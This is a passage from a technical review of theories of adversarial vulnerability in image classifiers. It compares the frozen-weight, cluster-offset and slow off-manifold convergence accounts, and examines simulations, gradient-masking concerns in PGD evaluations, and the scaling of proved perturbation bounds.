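The assumptions require the cluster centres to remain nearly orthogonal after the offsets are added, which limits τ² to order d/D. The total length of an offset, τ√g, therefore cannot exceed order √d. As Haldar and colleagues acknowledge, the off-manifold ℓ2 bound then levels off as g grows instead of falling to zero, at a value comparable to the on-manifold bound or somewhat larger. If τ could stay fixed, the bound would fall as 1/√g.

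Haldar and colleagues emphasise that the off-manifold ℓ∞ bound falls to zero as D grows. This happens because a step of fixed length changes each coordinate less when it is spread over more of them. In their model, the input also keeps about the same length as D grows, so its coordinates shrink at about the same rate as the changes made to them. The on-manifold ℓ∞ bound stays constant only because the proof allows the signal to be concentrated in a few coordinates. When Haldar and colleagues spread the signal randomly over all coordinates in a simulation, the on-manifold ℓ∞ norm also approached zero.

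The assumptions also require the offsets to be long compared with the noise. With two clusters, each offset must have length above 53, while the noise has length at most 1. With the constants in the proof, d would have to be at least about 79 million to keep the centres nearly orthogonal despite such offsets. The on-manifold half of the proof, but not the off-manifold half, also needs τ√d to be large. This rules out letting D grow without limit at a fixed d, because τ would then shrink to zero. The theorem therefore does not cover what Haldar and colleagues say about on-manifold perturbations in that limit.

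A linear estimate gives a better idea of the sizes involved. With orthogonal centres and offsets, and weights in proportion to both, a purely off-manifold attack needs a step of (d + s²)/(s√K), and a purely on-manifold attack needs (d + s²)/√(d·K). For d = 100 and K = 10:

| Length of offset, s | Length of input | Off-manifold step | On-manifold step | Unrestricted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
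| 10 | 14 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

With short offsets, the off-manifold step is three times as long as the input, so the network is safe from it in practice. In general, the on-manifold step is s/√d times as long as the off-manifold step, so the two are equal when the offset is as long as the centre. Shamir and colleagues measured on-manifold perturbations about four to six times as long as off-manifold ones in real image classifiers. Offsets alone could produce that ratio only if they were four to six times as long as the part of the signal within the manifold, which the model's assumptions rule out.

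The dimension gap appears in these estimates only through s. If the offsets' total length stays the same, adding off-manifold directions does not change the ℓ2 norm of any step.

### Whether the data are still d-dimensional

Offsets that differ between clusters carry information about the label. Someone who saw only the off-manifold part of an input could compare it with the offsets to identify the cluster, and therefore the class. The network has therefore learned a pattern that holds on both training data and new data, whereas in the model of Melamed and colleagues it extrapolates in off-manifold directions without information from the data.

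Whether the attack counts as off-manifold depends on the definition. Each cluster is a d-dimensional flat piece with a constant offset, so the offset directions are orthogonal to the tangent space at every example. By this local definition, the attack leaves the manifold. But the clusters together span a subspace with up to d + K dimensions (110 in the example above), and the attack lies entirely within it because it is a combination of offsets. By the definition that Melamed and colleagues use, the attack is therefore on-manifold.

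This difference affects how troubling the errors are, because a step along the offsets moves the input towards the other class, while a step orthogonal to the whole data subspace does not. With offsets of length 10, the off-manifold step of length 6.3 in the table reduces the distance to every centre of the other class from 20 to 19. The network is still fragile, since the input remains far closer to its own cluster, but the error is more like those in the theorem of Frei and colleagues than those caused by frozen weights.

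Haldar and colleagues support their choice of d with estimates of intrinsic dimension, which are similar for single CIFAR-10 classes and for all classes together. These estimates are consistent with separate low-dimensional pieces, but most of them depend only on an image's nearest neighbours, so they don't measure how the pieces are offset from one another. The model depends on those offsets, which Haldar and colleagues did not measure in image data.

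### Simulations with a growing ambient dimension

In their first simulation, Haldar and colleagues fixed d at 100 and increased D. They drew 1,000 training points around random cluster centres, mapped them into D dimensions and gave each cluster a random offset of length about 1 or about √d = 10. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 2,000 neurons on these points for 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and repeated this 10 times. They then looked for the perturbation size at which a 20-step attack reduced robust accuracy to 10%, because finding the smallest perturbation for each input would take too much computation.

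Haldar and colleagues report that the thresholds for on-manifold and off-manifold ℓ2 attacks changed with D as their theorem predicts. When they let the attack move in any direction, the on-manifold share of its perturbation shrank as D grew. A network with random off-manifold weights would also show this second result, because the off-manifold part of its gradient grows with g/D, so the result does not single out their explanation.

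Two further runs address this problem. One started from weights 100 times smaller, and the other used strong weight decay for 500 steps, which at the stated step size shrinks a frozen component to about 0.7% of its starting size. Robustness improved only slightly in both runs, and the networks remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks as before. Random starting weights can hardly explain the remaining vulnerability, so these runs are the best evidence that trained networks come to depend on offsets. However, the data contained offsets by design, and Haldar and colleagues do not report a run without them, which would have shown how much of the vulnerability the offsets cause.

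A second simulation fixed D at 2,000 and increased d, and the networks became more robust, as the theory predicts for a smaller gap. But the centres' length grows as √d in this simulation, so raising d also moves the clusters further apart. That alone would make the networks more robust, even against on-manifold attacks.

### Padded digits and larger photographs

To increase the ambient dimension D of real images, Haldar and colleagues surrounded each MNIST digit with a grey border P pixels wide. This leaves the distances between images unchanged and gives D = (28 + 2P)². (The paper gives the increase as 4P² + 2P, but the correct formula is 4P² + 112P.) A border of 3 pixels raises D from 784 to 1,156. They trained a small convolutional network on the padded digits for 10 passes through the data, then repeated the experiment, stopping training at a loss of 0.02. They averaged the results over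 30 runs.

After 10 passes, networks trained on images with wider borders were fooled by smaller ℓ2 perturbations, though the effect levelled off as the borders widened. These networks were also less robust to ℓ∞ perturbations. The same was true on Fashion-MNIST, where only ℓ∞ perturbations were tested.

The border adds off-manifold directions, but it is the same grey for every digit, so it carries no information about the class and leaves the offsets between clusters the same length. By the linear estimate, class-specific offsets should therefore not make the padded networks any more fragile in the ℓ2 norm, and something else must be responsible. One candidate is the weights on the border pixels. According to the formula for fully trained weights, a shared grey level gives each border pixel a weight of half the neuron's bias, so an attacker could shift every neuron at once by darkening or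 lightening the border. Another candidate is the larger first fully connected layer, which takes 1,568 inputs for unpadded digits and 4,608 for a border of 10 pixels. The additional weights all start out random.

Adding a border also strengthens an ℓ∞ attack by giving it more pixels to change. With a 3-pixel border, the same ℓ∞ norm allows a 21% larger ℓ2 norm, although the digit stays the same size.

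In the third image experiment, Haldar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to distinguish ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. The estimates of intrinsic dimension hardly changed across resolutions.

| Image side, in pixels | Ambient dimension D | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood (nearest neighbours) | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
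| 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

All the networks reached about 99% accuracy after 20 passes. Under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255, those trained on larger images were more vulnerable.

Enlarging an image increases both its ℓ2 norm and that of the perturbation, so this comparison avoids the bias of the padding experiment. For a linear classifier, Tanay and Griffin had found that enlarging digits made perturbations no more effective relative to the images. The ResNet-18 result therefore needs an explanation, but the dimension gap is only one possibility. Shrinking a photograph to 64 pixels removes fine textures that a network could rely on and that attackers could exploit at 320 pixels. Another possible explanation is that a standard ResNet-18 reduces each side by a factor of 32, so it classifies the smallest images from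 a 2 × 2 grid of features and the largest from a 10 × 10 grid.

The theorem concerns losses that approach zero, and none of these image classifiers was trained that far. A loss of 0.02 corresponds to a typical confidence of 98% in the correct class. Haldar and colleagues also trained them with Adam, for which the formula for the weights may not hold. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation for margins defined by a general norm of the weights. If that norm is not the ordinary length, the optimality conditions no longer make each weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. The experiments with padding and resolution show that a larger ambient dimension can accompany greater vulnerability, but they don't show that offsets cause it.

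### Can fully trained networks be robust?

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works because it removes the dimension gap. The perturbed examples fill a small ball around each original example, so the training data extend in all D dimensions. This would also explain why adversarial training needs so many examples, although they offer it as motivation and did not test it.

A change to the network may be enough. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study almost the same clustered data as Frei and colleagues, with K orthogonal centres of length 1. They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version,

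max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is the ordinary ReLU for p = 1. For larger p, a neuron responds much more weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weight vector.

One classifier has ReLU neurons that point to the average of all the cluster centres in a class. It is accurate, but a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K (about 0.32 for K = 10) makes it misclassify. A second classifier has polynomial neurons with p ≥ 2, each pointing to a single centre, and withstands perturbations up to nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. No classifier can do much better, because √2/2 is half the distance between two centres.

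The difference comes from how small contributions add up. An attacker can move an input by 0.2 towards each of five centres of the other class, a step of length 0.45. Under a ReLU, the five contributions sum to 1. Squaring reduces each to 0.04, so they sum to only 0.2. The biases in the robust network of Frei and colleagues have a similar effect, since they set the output of every neuron with a small input to zero. Min and Vidal note that gradient descent does not find that network, but they expect it to find theirs.

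This expectation is partly conjecture. Min and Vidal prove the robustness of the two classifiers, but not that training leads to them. They show that early in training from very small weights, with only the cluster centres as training examples, ReLU neurons close to the class average stay close to it. Polynomial neurons with p of at least 3 do not move towards the average and tend to stay near single centres.

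Their simulation supports the rest of the conjecture. They trained networks with 2,000 neurons on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, from starting weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The ReLU neurons learned the two class averages. With p = 3, the neurons learned all 10 centres, and the network was much more robust.

If offsets help separate the clusters, then by the same argument the network should resist attacks along them. In the example with d = 100, K = 10 and offsets of length 10, each full centre is about 14 long. A network with one polynomial neuron per centre would withstand any perturbation shorter than about 10, whether on or off the manifold, while the max-margin estimate is 4.5. Min and Vidal did not test this case. Their very small starting weights would also leave almost no frozen components, so their simulation removes both sources of fragility at once.

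On real data, Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, starting from weights of ordinary size. Networks with larger p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal found that the hidden-layer outputs were more varied when p was larger, and conjecture that this explains the gain. They got similar improvements using features that a pretrained network extracted from Caltech256, a collection of object photographs.

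Later work has made parts of this picture rigorous. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in its setting, each neuron trained by gradient descent learns a weighted average of useful features, and argues that this averaging is a key reason deep networks are not robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, whose title indicates a convergence proof for the kind of data Min and Vidal studied, Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of equal length.

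## Slow learning off the manifold, and what longer training changes

Real images vary a little in nearly every direction, so training does change a network's off-manifold weights, though perhaps very slowly. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that this slowness can make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They call a direction on-manifold if the data vary a lot along it and off-manifold if the data vary little, instead of defining off-manifold directions as orthogonal to an exact subspace. Off-manifold directions in this sense carry finer details that may still help to tell the classes apart. The theorems and accuracies described here come from a draft they circulated in 2024.

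### Why low-variance directions learn slowly

The argument is easiest to see in logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier on the logistic loss. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and its curvature along any direction is roughly proportional to the data's variance in that direction. Let a be the error in the weight on an on-manifold coordinate with standard deviation σ∥, and b the error in the weight on an off-manifold coordinate with standard deviation σ⊥. Up to a constant factor, the loss is then ½(σ∥²a² + σ⊥²b²), and a gradient step of size η multiplies a by 1 − ησ∥² and b by 1 − ησ⊥².

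Both weights must share one step size η. If η exceeds 2/σ∥², each step overshoots and a grows without limit, so the largest variance limits the step size. At η = 1/σ∥², a single step reduces a to zero but only multiplies b by 1 − (σ⊥/σ∥)². If the off-manifold variance is 10,000 times smaller, halving b takes about 6,900 steps, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000. With any smaller step size, b still needs about 10,000 times as many steps as a. A loss with such unequal curvatures is called ill-conditioned.

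In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 trailing principal components have on average about 1/250 of the variance of a leading one. By the same estimate, the weights along a trailing component need about 250 times as many steps as those along a leading one. The ratio is even larger relative to the component with the most variance, which sets the cap.

In the limiting case where σ⊥ is zero, b never changes, which gives the frozen components that Melamed and colleagues describe. With a variance ratio of 10,000 and η = 1/σ∥², about 90% of the initial error in b remains after 1,000 steps. Random starting weights can therefore persist through a normal training run even if the data are not exactly flat.

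### Why overlap between the classes matters

Haldar and colleagues are more concerned with useful off-manifold weights that training fails to build up. In their data model, the on-manifold part of each class fills a d-dimensional box with sides of length l, and the two boxes overlap in a smaller box with sides of length k. The overlap coefficient,

ν = (k/l)^d,

is the share of each class's examples that lie in the region common to both. It falls quickly with d: if k is half of l, ν is 0.5 in one dimension but about 0.001 in ten. In the g off-manifold directions, each class spreads narrowly around a centre of its own, with standard deviation σ⊥ in every coordinate.

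If the boxes do not overlap, on-manifold features are enough to classify every example, and gradient descent learns them quickly. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the classifier can then be robust without any off-manifold features. If the boxes overlap, only off-manifold features can separate the examples in the shared region. Until the network learns these features, its decision boundary passes through or very close to those examples.

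A small example shows both the benefit of learning the off-manifold features and a cost. The coordinate x₁ ranges evenly from −1 to 9 in class +1 and from −9 to 1 in class −1, so l = 10, k = 2 and ν = 0.2. The off-manifold coordinate x₂ is 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. The classifier's score is v₁x₁ + v₂x₂. Because x₂ varies little, v₂ takes about 2,400 times as many steps to learn as v₁, and the ratio v₂/v₁ rises slowly during training.

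| v₂/v₁ | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 norm 0.05 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 norm 0.2 | Distance from (4, 0.1) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 89.5% | 88% | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.14 |

Accuracy reaches 100% when the ratio passes 10, but the examples at the edge of the overlap are still almost on the boundary. Further training moves the boundary away from them without changing any prediction on the data. Robustness to small perturbations therefore keeps improving long after accuracy reaches 100%, as Haldar and colleagues predict.

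All the other examples become more vulnerable. Once fully trained, this classifier relies on x₂ alone, so a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 changes every prediction. With ν = 0.2, most examples were much safer when the classifier ignored x₂. A nonlinear network could avoid this trade-off by using x₂ only in the overlap, but a linear classifier must apply the same weights everywhere.

This cost is close to the problem described by Haldar and colleagues in 2024, who argued that networks are fragile because they do learn off-manifold offsets. The two accounts are compatible because they assume different data. The clusters in the 2024 model are already well separated on the manifold, so a network could classify them without the offsets, but it needs the offsets when classes overlap.

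The conclusion that separated classes are safe also requires that the off-manifold weights start near zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the score x₁ + 10x₂ separates the classes perfectly along x₁ but is fragile because of the leftover weight on x₂. Separation even helps such weights persist, because the loss soon becomes tiny and its gradient barely changes them. Missing off-manifold features therefore cause harm only when the classes overlap, while random weights that training has not yet removed can cause harm even without overlap.

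### The convergence theorems

Haldar and colleagues prove their results for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks. These networks have no ReLUs, so their output is w·(Ax), where the matrix A holds the first layer's weights and the vector w holds the second's. Each network is still a linear classifier, with weights θ = Aᵀw, but gradient descent follows a different path than in logistic regression because it adjusts A and w separately. For these networks, the proofs cover training that updates one layer at a time and keeps the columns of A orthogonal.

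One theorem gives the number of steps for the weights to come within δ of their best values, when the step size is of order 1/σ∥². For the on-manifold weights, this number is of order log(1/δ). For the off-manifold weights, it is of order

(σ∥/σ⊥)² · log(1/δ).

Another theorem shows why the difference can be hard to see in the loss. If training adjusts only the on-manifold weights, the best resulting classifier classifies everything outside the overlap with near certainty and gives a score of zero inside it. An example with score zero has a loss of log 2, so the average loss cannot fall below about ν·log 2. Training reaches any loss above this level quickly, at a rate that does not depend on σ⊥, but any further improvement comes at the slow rate. With ν = 0.01, the level is about 0.007, low enough that most people would think training had finished. Haldar and colleagues call this an illusion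 of convergence.

The draft states the theorems as lower bounds on the number of steps, but the proofs give upper bounds on the remaining error. They show that this many steps are enough, but don't show that fewer would fail. The calculation with a and b shows that fewer would fail when training is near the minimum, where the loss is approximately quadratic.

The factor (σ∥/σ⊥)² also overstates the delay along the line between the two off-manifold centres, which is the direction that matters most. The term σ⊥ measures only the spread within each class, but the curvature along this line also depends on how far apart the centres are. In the example above, the spread within each class is zero, so the formula gives an infinite number of steps, yet gradient descent does learn to use x₂. If two equally common classes lie at least 2r apart along some direction, the standard deviation of the whole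 dataset in that direction is at least r, so the delay is at most about (σ∥/r)². A 10,000-fold delay therefore requires r to be at most 1% of σ∥. Since r is also the minimum distance between the examples and a boundary midway between the classes, the robustness gains lost to slow learning are mostly small.

The proofs confine the weights to a bounded region because, on separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights. Within that region, the convergence rate depends on the smallest curvature of the loss. Curvature falls steeply as scores grow, and at a score of 10 it is about 5,500 times smaller than at 0. The rates therefore describe training while scores are moderate, and learning slows further once most examples have large scores.

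### Experiments with longer training

To test the prediction, Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on unperturbed images for far longer than usual, with 1,000 passes through MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 4,000 through CIFAR-10. They repeated each experiment 10 times.

Haldar and colleagues also tried a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. Newton's method, the standard example, divides the step in each direction by the curvature there, so it would remove both a and b in a single step, but it requires too much computation for a network with many weights. They instead used KFAC, which approximates the curvature one layer at a time by combining two much smaller matrices, and fed the result into Adam. They had only one graphics processor and left KFAC out of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

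After each pass through the training data, test images were attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the sign of the loss gradient and keeps the total change within an ℓ∞ limit. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes, and accuracy on unperturbed test images stayed near 100% on MNIST and near 95% on Fashion-MNIST for most of the training. But accuracy on the attacked images kept rising for every perturbation size, and it rose much faster with KFAC.

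| Dataset | Optimiser | ℓ∞ norm | Steps in the attack | Robust accuracy after long training | Earlier results that the draft cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | 38 | about 80% | 3.5% with ordinary training |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | 38 | about 40% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 8/255 | 4 | about 60% | 0% with ordinary training, 47% with adversarial training |

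(The numbers of steps follow from the draft's rule of one step of 2/255 for every 2/255 of perturbation, rounded down.)

The improvement disappeared when Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance over each batch of examples. They connect this to earlier theory on simpler models, in which batch normalisation favours solutions that give all training examples the same margin instead of maximising the smallest margin.

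These experiments test the theory only indirectly, because they track accuracy and don't measure how much the classes overlap in high-variance directions or whether the off-manifold weights are still changing. The theorems also concern plain gradient descent, while all the networks were trained with Adam. *Adaptive norms for deep learning with regularized Newton methods* (2019) describes Adam and similar methods as a popular alternative for ill-conditioned problems because they adjust the step size for each weight. This adjustment removes the bottleneck if the low-variance directions line up with individual weights, but not in general.

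The advantage of KFAC is also hard to attribute to accurate curvature estimates alone. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods* (2025) cites a finding by Benzing that KFAC generally trains faster and generalises better than natural gradient descent, the method it approximates. KFAC by itself could not train weights that are exactly frozen, because their gradient is zero and rescaling leaves it at zero.

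### Whether the attacks were strong enough

On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ordinary images was apparently more robust than one trained against adversarial perturbations. This is surprising enough to warrant checking the attack. A possible explanation is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attack no usable direction even though adversarial examples exist. The draft calls such performance unprecedented, while the published abstract claims only that robustness improves significantly.

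Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe how large scores produce this problem. Standard PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the version of the logistic loss for several classes. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores of the classes, p₁, p₂ and so on their predicted probabilities, and y the correct class, this gradient is

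−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ·∇zᵢ over the other classes.

As the correct class's score rises further above the others, p_y approaches 1 and both terms approach zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign still works when the gradient is small, but computers round very small numbers to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, 1 − p_y becomes exactly zero once the correct score leads by about 17, so the gradient loses the term for the correct class's score. At a lead of about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero, and the attack stops changing the input.

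Multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes no prediction, so it should not affect robustness. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD and found that nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. When they divided the scores by a constant before the attack, PGD worked and the measured robust accuracy fell. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) likewise reports that accuracy under PGD changes markedly when the scores are rescaled, and warns that ever-growing weights can make gradients vanish. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), an attack with rescaled scores exposed gradient masking in a defence that had looked robust.

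Training for hundreds of passes at a loss near zero tends to produce very large scores. Masking would also explain the pattern in the experiments. Measured robustness would rise with training time, and sooner under an optimiser that increases the scores faster. Batch normalisation would suppress the effect because it cancels growth in the weights of the layers before it, leaving mainly the last layer to raise the scores.

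The attack was also weak because it used a fixed step size and a single start. On CIFAR-10, its four steps of 2/255 add up to the permitted 8/255, so an attack that begins at the original image changes a pixel by the full amount only if all four steps move that pixel in the same direction.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as a minimum test for any claim of robustness. One attack replaces the cross-entropy loss with a ratio of score differences, which does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same positive factor. Another, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses gradients of score differences and is also unaffected by rescaling. A third, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two classifiers, they measured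 lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was over 10 percentage points.

The draft reports none of these checks, so its experiments cannot rule out masked gradients. Longer training may well improve robustness, as the theory predicts for overlapping classes, but the reported accuracies are not reliable evidence of how much. Repeating the PGD attacks after dividing the scores by 100 would be a quick first test.

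### Whether training removes the frozen components

The disagreement over frozen components also centres on scores that grow with training. In 2024, Haldar and colleagues wrote that the weights orthogonal to the data reach zero once training converges, so they cannot be the main cause of off-manifold fragility. Melamed and colleagues hold that training effectively stops long before then. Both are right, because they describe different stages of training.

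The frozen components never shrink. They lose influence only because the other weights keep growing, so how quickly they lose it depends on how fast those weights grow.

Suppose that every training example has the same correct score q. This is a simplification, but Melamed and colleagues cite an experiment by Vardi and colleagues in which over 90% of the training inputs shared the smallest correct score. For large q, the loss is about e^(−q), and so is the strength with which each example pulls on the output. If only the first layer is trained and no neuron switches on or off, q therefore grows at a rate of c·e^(−q) for some constant c. Starting from q₀, after training time t it reaches

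q = log(e^(q₀) + c·t),

so the score grows roughly like the logarithm of training time. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to it.

Meanwhile, the frozen part of the input gradient keeps the same length, about 0.68 in the CIFAR-10 example with half the neurons active. To first order, the off-manifold perturbation needed to change a prediction with score q has length q/0.68, so it grows in proportion to the score.

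| Correct score q | Loss | Training time, relative to q = 5 | Off-manifold perturbation (ℓ2 norm) | Share of the image's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 1 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 150 | 15 | 27% |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 million | 29 | 53% |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 74 | 133% |

Raising the score from 5 to 50 makes the necessary perturbation ten times as long, which is longer than the image. If training takes 1,000 steps to reach a score of 5, it would take over 10²² steps to reach 50, or about a billion years at a million steps per second. Training a hundred times longer is feasible, but it would raise the score only to about 9.6, which would not quite double the length of the perturbation.

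Rounding would end such a run much earlier. With a width of 10,000, a step size of 0.1 and a loss averaged over the examples, single-precision arithmetic rounds away updates to a weight of typical size once scores reach about 14. The perturbation would then be about 37% of the image's length. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights remain a factor in practice, because training time is finite.

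The frozen components can stop providing the shortest route to the decision boundary well before they become negligible. Along the manifold, the score and the gradient grow together, so the distance to the boundary stays roughly constant as the weights grow. If that distance is 10, the frozen components offer a shorter route only while the score is below about 6.8. If the classes are further apart and the distance is 30, they do so up to a score of about 20, which plain gradient descent would hardly reach. For a given training time, frozen components therefore matter most when the classes are well separated on the manifold. The fragility that comes from missing off-manifold features arises when the classes overlap.

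This calculation does not apply to Adam. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink as the loss falls, and scores can grow much faster than the logarithm of training time. Their growth slows only when the gradients become comparable to a small constant in Adam's divisor, by default 10⁻⁸. But Adam generally changes the off-manifold weights too, so the growing scores have no fixed off-manifold component to outweigh.

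## How small is the perturbation? Comparing the proved rates

The accounts also give different bounds on the length of the perturbation that changes a prediction, and these are hard to compare directly because they assume inputs of different lengths. Haldar and colleagues conclude that, for offsets of a suitable size, their off-manifold bound is similar to that of Melamed and colleagues, since both contain the factor √(D/g). But inputs have length about √d in Haldar and colleagues' model and √D in Melamed and colleagues'. With 153 data dimensions and 784 pixels, these lengths are about 12 and 28. If D grows while d stays fixed, a perturbation of length 5 remains the same fraction of an input of length √d but becomes negligible relative to one of length √D.

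### Perturbation length as a share of input length

Dividing the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by that of the input removes this difference. Rescaling the inputs and the first-layer weights in opposite directions, as in the analysis of random networks, leaves this ratio unchanged. If the network is linear around x, the ratio for the shortest successful perturbation is

‖z‖ / ‖x‖ = |N(x)| / (‖x‖·‖∇N(x)‖).

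Wang and colleagues use inputs of length 1 and starting weights of variance 1, while Melamed and colleagues use inputs of length √D and variance 1/D. These are the same random network in different units. The printed bounds are 1/√D for lazy networks and |N(x)|·√(D/g) for networks with frozen components. Relative to input length, both are of order 1/√D when the score N(x) is of order 1 and g is a fixed share of D, so the difference between the printed bounds does not show that lazy networks are far more fragile.

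For Wang and colleagues, the input has length 1, so the relative length is also of order 1/√D. For Melamed and colleagues, dividing by √D gives

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) / √g,

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the prediction. If k′ is a fixed share of the width m, this is of order |N(x)|/√g.

Haldar and colleagues bound the off-manifold perturbation by d/(c·τ·√(K·g)), up to a constant, where c is the smaller class's share of the K clusters and τ² is the variance of each offset coordinate. Dividing by √d gives √d/(c·τ·√(K·g)). Their assumptions allow τ² to be at most of order d/D, and τ² = d/D turns this ratio into

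√(D/g) / (c·√K).

As D grows with d fixed, √(D/g) approaches 1, so the ratio levels off at 1/(c·√K) instead of shrinking to zero. With the smaller variance τ² = 1/D, each offset has length about 1 and the ratio is √d times as large.

The table gives the values of these formulas for two image sizes, with all constant factors set to 1. We use d = 153 for D = 784 and d = 216 for D = 3,072, the numbers of principal components that hold 95% of the variance of MNIST and CIFAR-10, respectively. N(x), the size of the score, is also 1, and there are ten clusters, five in each class.

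| Result | Input length | Perturbation length | Relative length | D = 784 | D = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1/√D | 1/√D | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Melamed and colleagues | √D | N(x)·√(D/g) | N(x)/√g | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Haldar and colleagues, τ² = d/D | about √d | √d·√(D/g)/(c·√K) | √(D/g)/(c·√K) | 71% | 66% |
| Haldar and colleagues, τ² = 1/D | about √d | d·√(D/g)/(c·√K) | √d·√(D/g)/(c·√K) | 870% | 960% |

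The percentages show how the bounds scale and are not predictions for real classifiers. Quadrupling the number of pixels roughly halves the first two but hardly changes the third.

The perturbation's size depends on the score as much as on the dimension. The score stays of order 1 in the lazy ball, but training can raise it elsewhere. Melamed and colleagues expect training to stop when the score reaches (log D)². Suppose it reaches that level, nearly all directions are off-manifold, and half the network's neurons are active. The linear estimate of the perturbation is then √2·(log D)²/√D times the input's length. This falls below 100% of the input's length only when D exceeds about 20,000, and below 10% only when D is near 15 million.

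### Shorter offsets give a larger bound

The bound of Haldar and colleagues has τ in the denominator, so halving the offsets doubles it, in line with the earlier linear estimates. This contradicts their statement that for smaller τ² their rate is smaller than that of Melamed and colleagues. One of the simulations uses τ² = 1/D, which their assumptions rule out because they require offsets much longer than 1.

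The rates depend differently on D partly because of how the input's length changes with D. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues assumes nothing about that length, and its bound on the perturbation itself, |N(x)|·√(D/g) up to constants, levels off as D grows. If the data had length √d, as in the model of Haldar and colleagues, the bound relative to the input's length would be |N(x)|·√(D/g)/√d, which also levels off for a given score. Adding black pixels around an image, for example, increases D without changing the image's length.

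When a photograph's resolution increases, by contrast, pixel values stay about the same size, so the image's length grows roughly as √D. The frozen weights do not adjust to longer inputs, and for a given score their relative bound falls as 1/√g. A fully trained network's weights do adjust, because they are weighted sums of the training inputs. Scaling the centres and offsets by the same factor also scales the perturbation by that factor, apart from small effects of the biases, so its relative length stays the same. The frozen-weight and offset accounts therefore do predict different trends for such images.

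### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

A perturbation of length r that changes g coordinates equally changes each one by r/√g. A random direction is less even. Its largest coordinate is typically up to about √(2·log 2g) times its average size, or roughly 4 times for the values of g used here, so its ℓ∞ norm is about

r · √(2·log 2g / g).

If r stays fixed, this tends to zero as g grows, as the off-manifold ℓ∞ bound of Haldar and colleagues does.

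The printed ℓ∞ bound is larger than this conversion of the ℓ2 bound by a factor of √K. The proof adds the largest coordinates of all K offsets, as if they fell on the same pixel with the same sign. A signed sum of K independent normal offsets is normal, with a standard deviation only √K times that of one offset, so the extra factor is unnecessary.

The input's coordinates shrink as well. With τ² = d/D, their root-mean-square size is √(2d/D), and dividing the ℓ∞ bound by this size gives (D/g)·√(log 2g)/c. With half the clusters in each class, this ratio is 6.6 at D = 784 and 6.3 at D = 3,072. It eventually grows again, very slowly, because of the logarithm.

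Melamed and colleagues leave the ℓ∞ norm to future work, but the conversion gives an estimate for their setting. For a CIFAR-10 image with a score of 1 and half the neurons active, the linear estimate of the off-manifold perturbation has a length of about 1.5. If it is spread over all 3,072 coordinates, it changes each by about 0.03 on average and the most affected one by about 0.1. For comparison, the image's own coordinates are about 1 in size.

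An attacker who only wants a small ℓ∞ norm can do better by changing every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient in that coordinate. For a random gradient, the required change is about 0.03 per coordinate. This step generally also has an on-manifold part, because taking signs does not keep it orthogonal to the data.

### How many inputs a perturbation fools

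The bounds so far concern one input at a time. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, bound the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the network using only perturbations in a chosen subspace V. They wanted to explain why attacks that know nothing about a network's weights can succeed with few queries. One such attack on ImageNet changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

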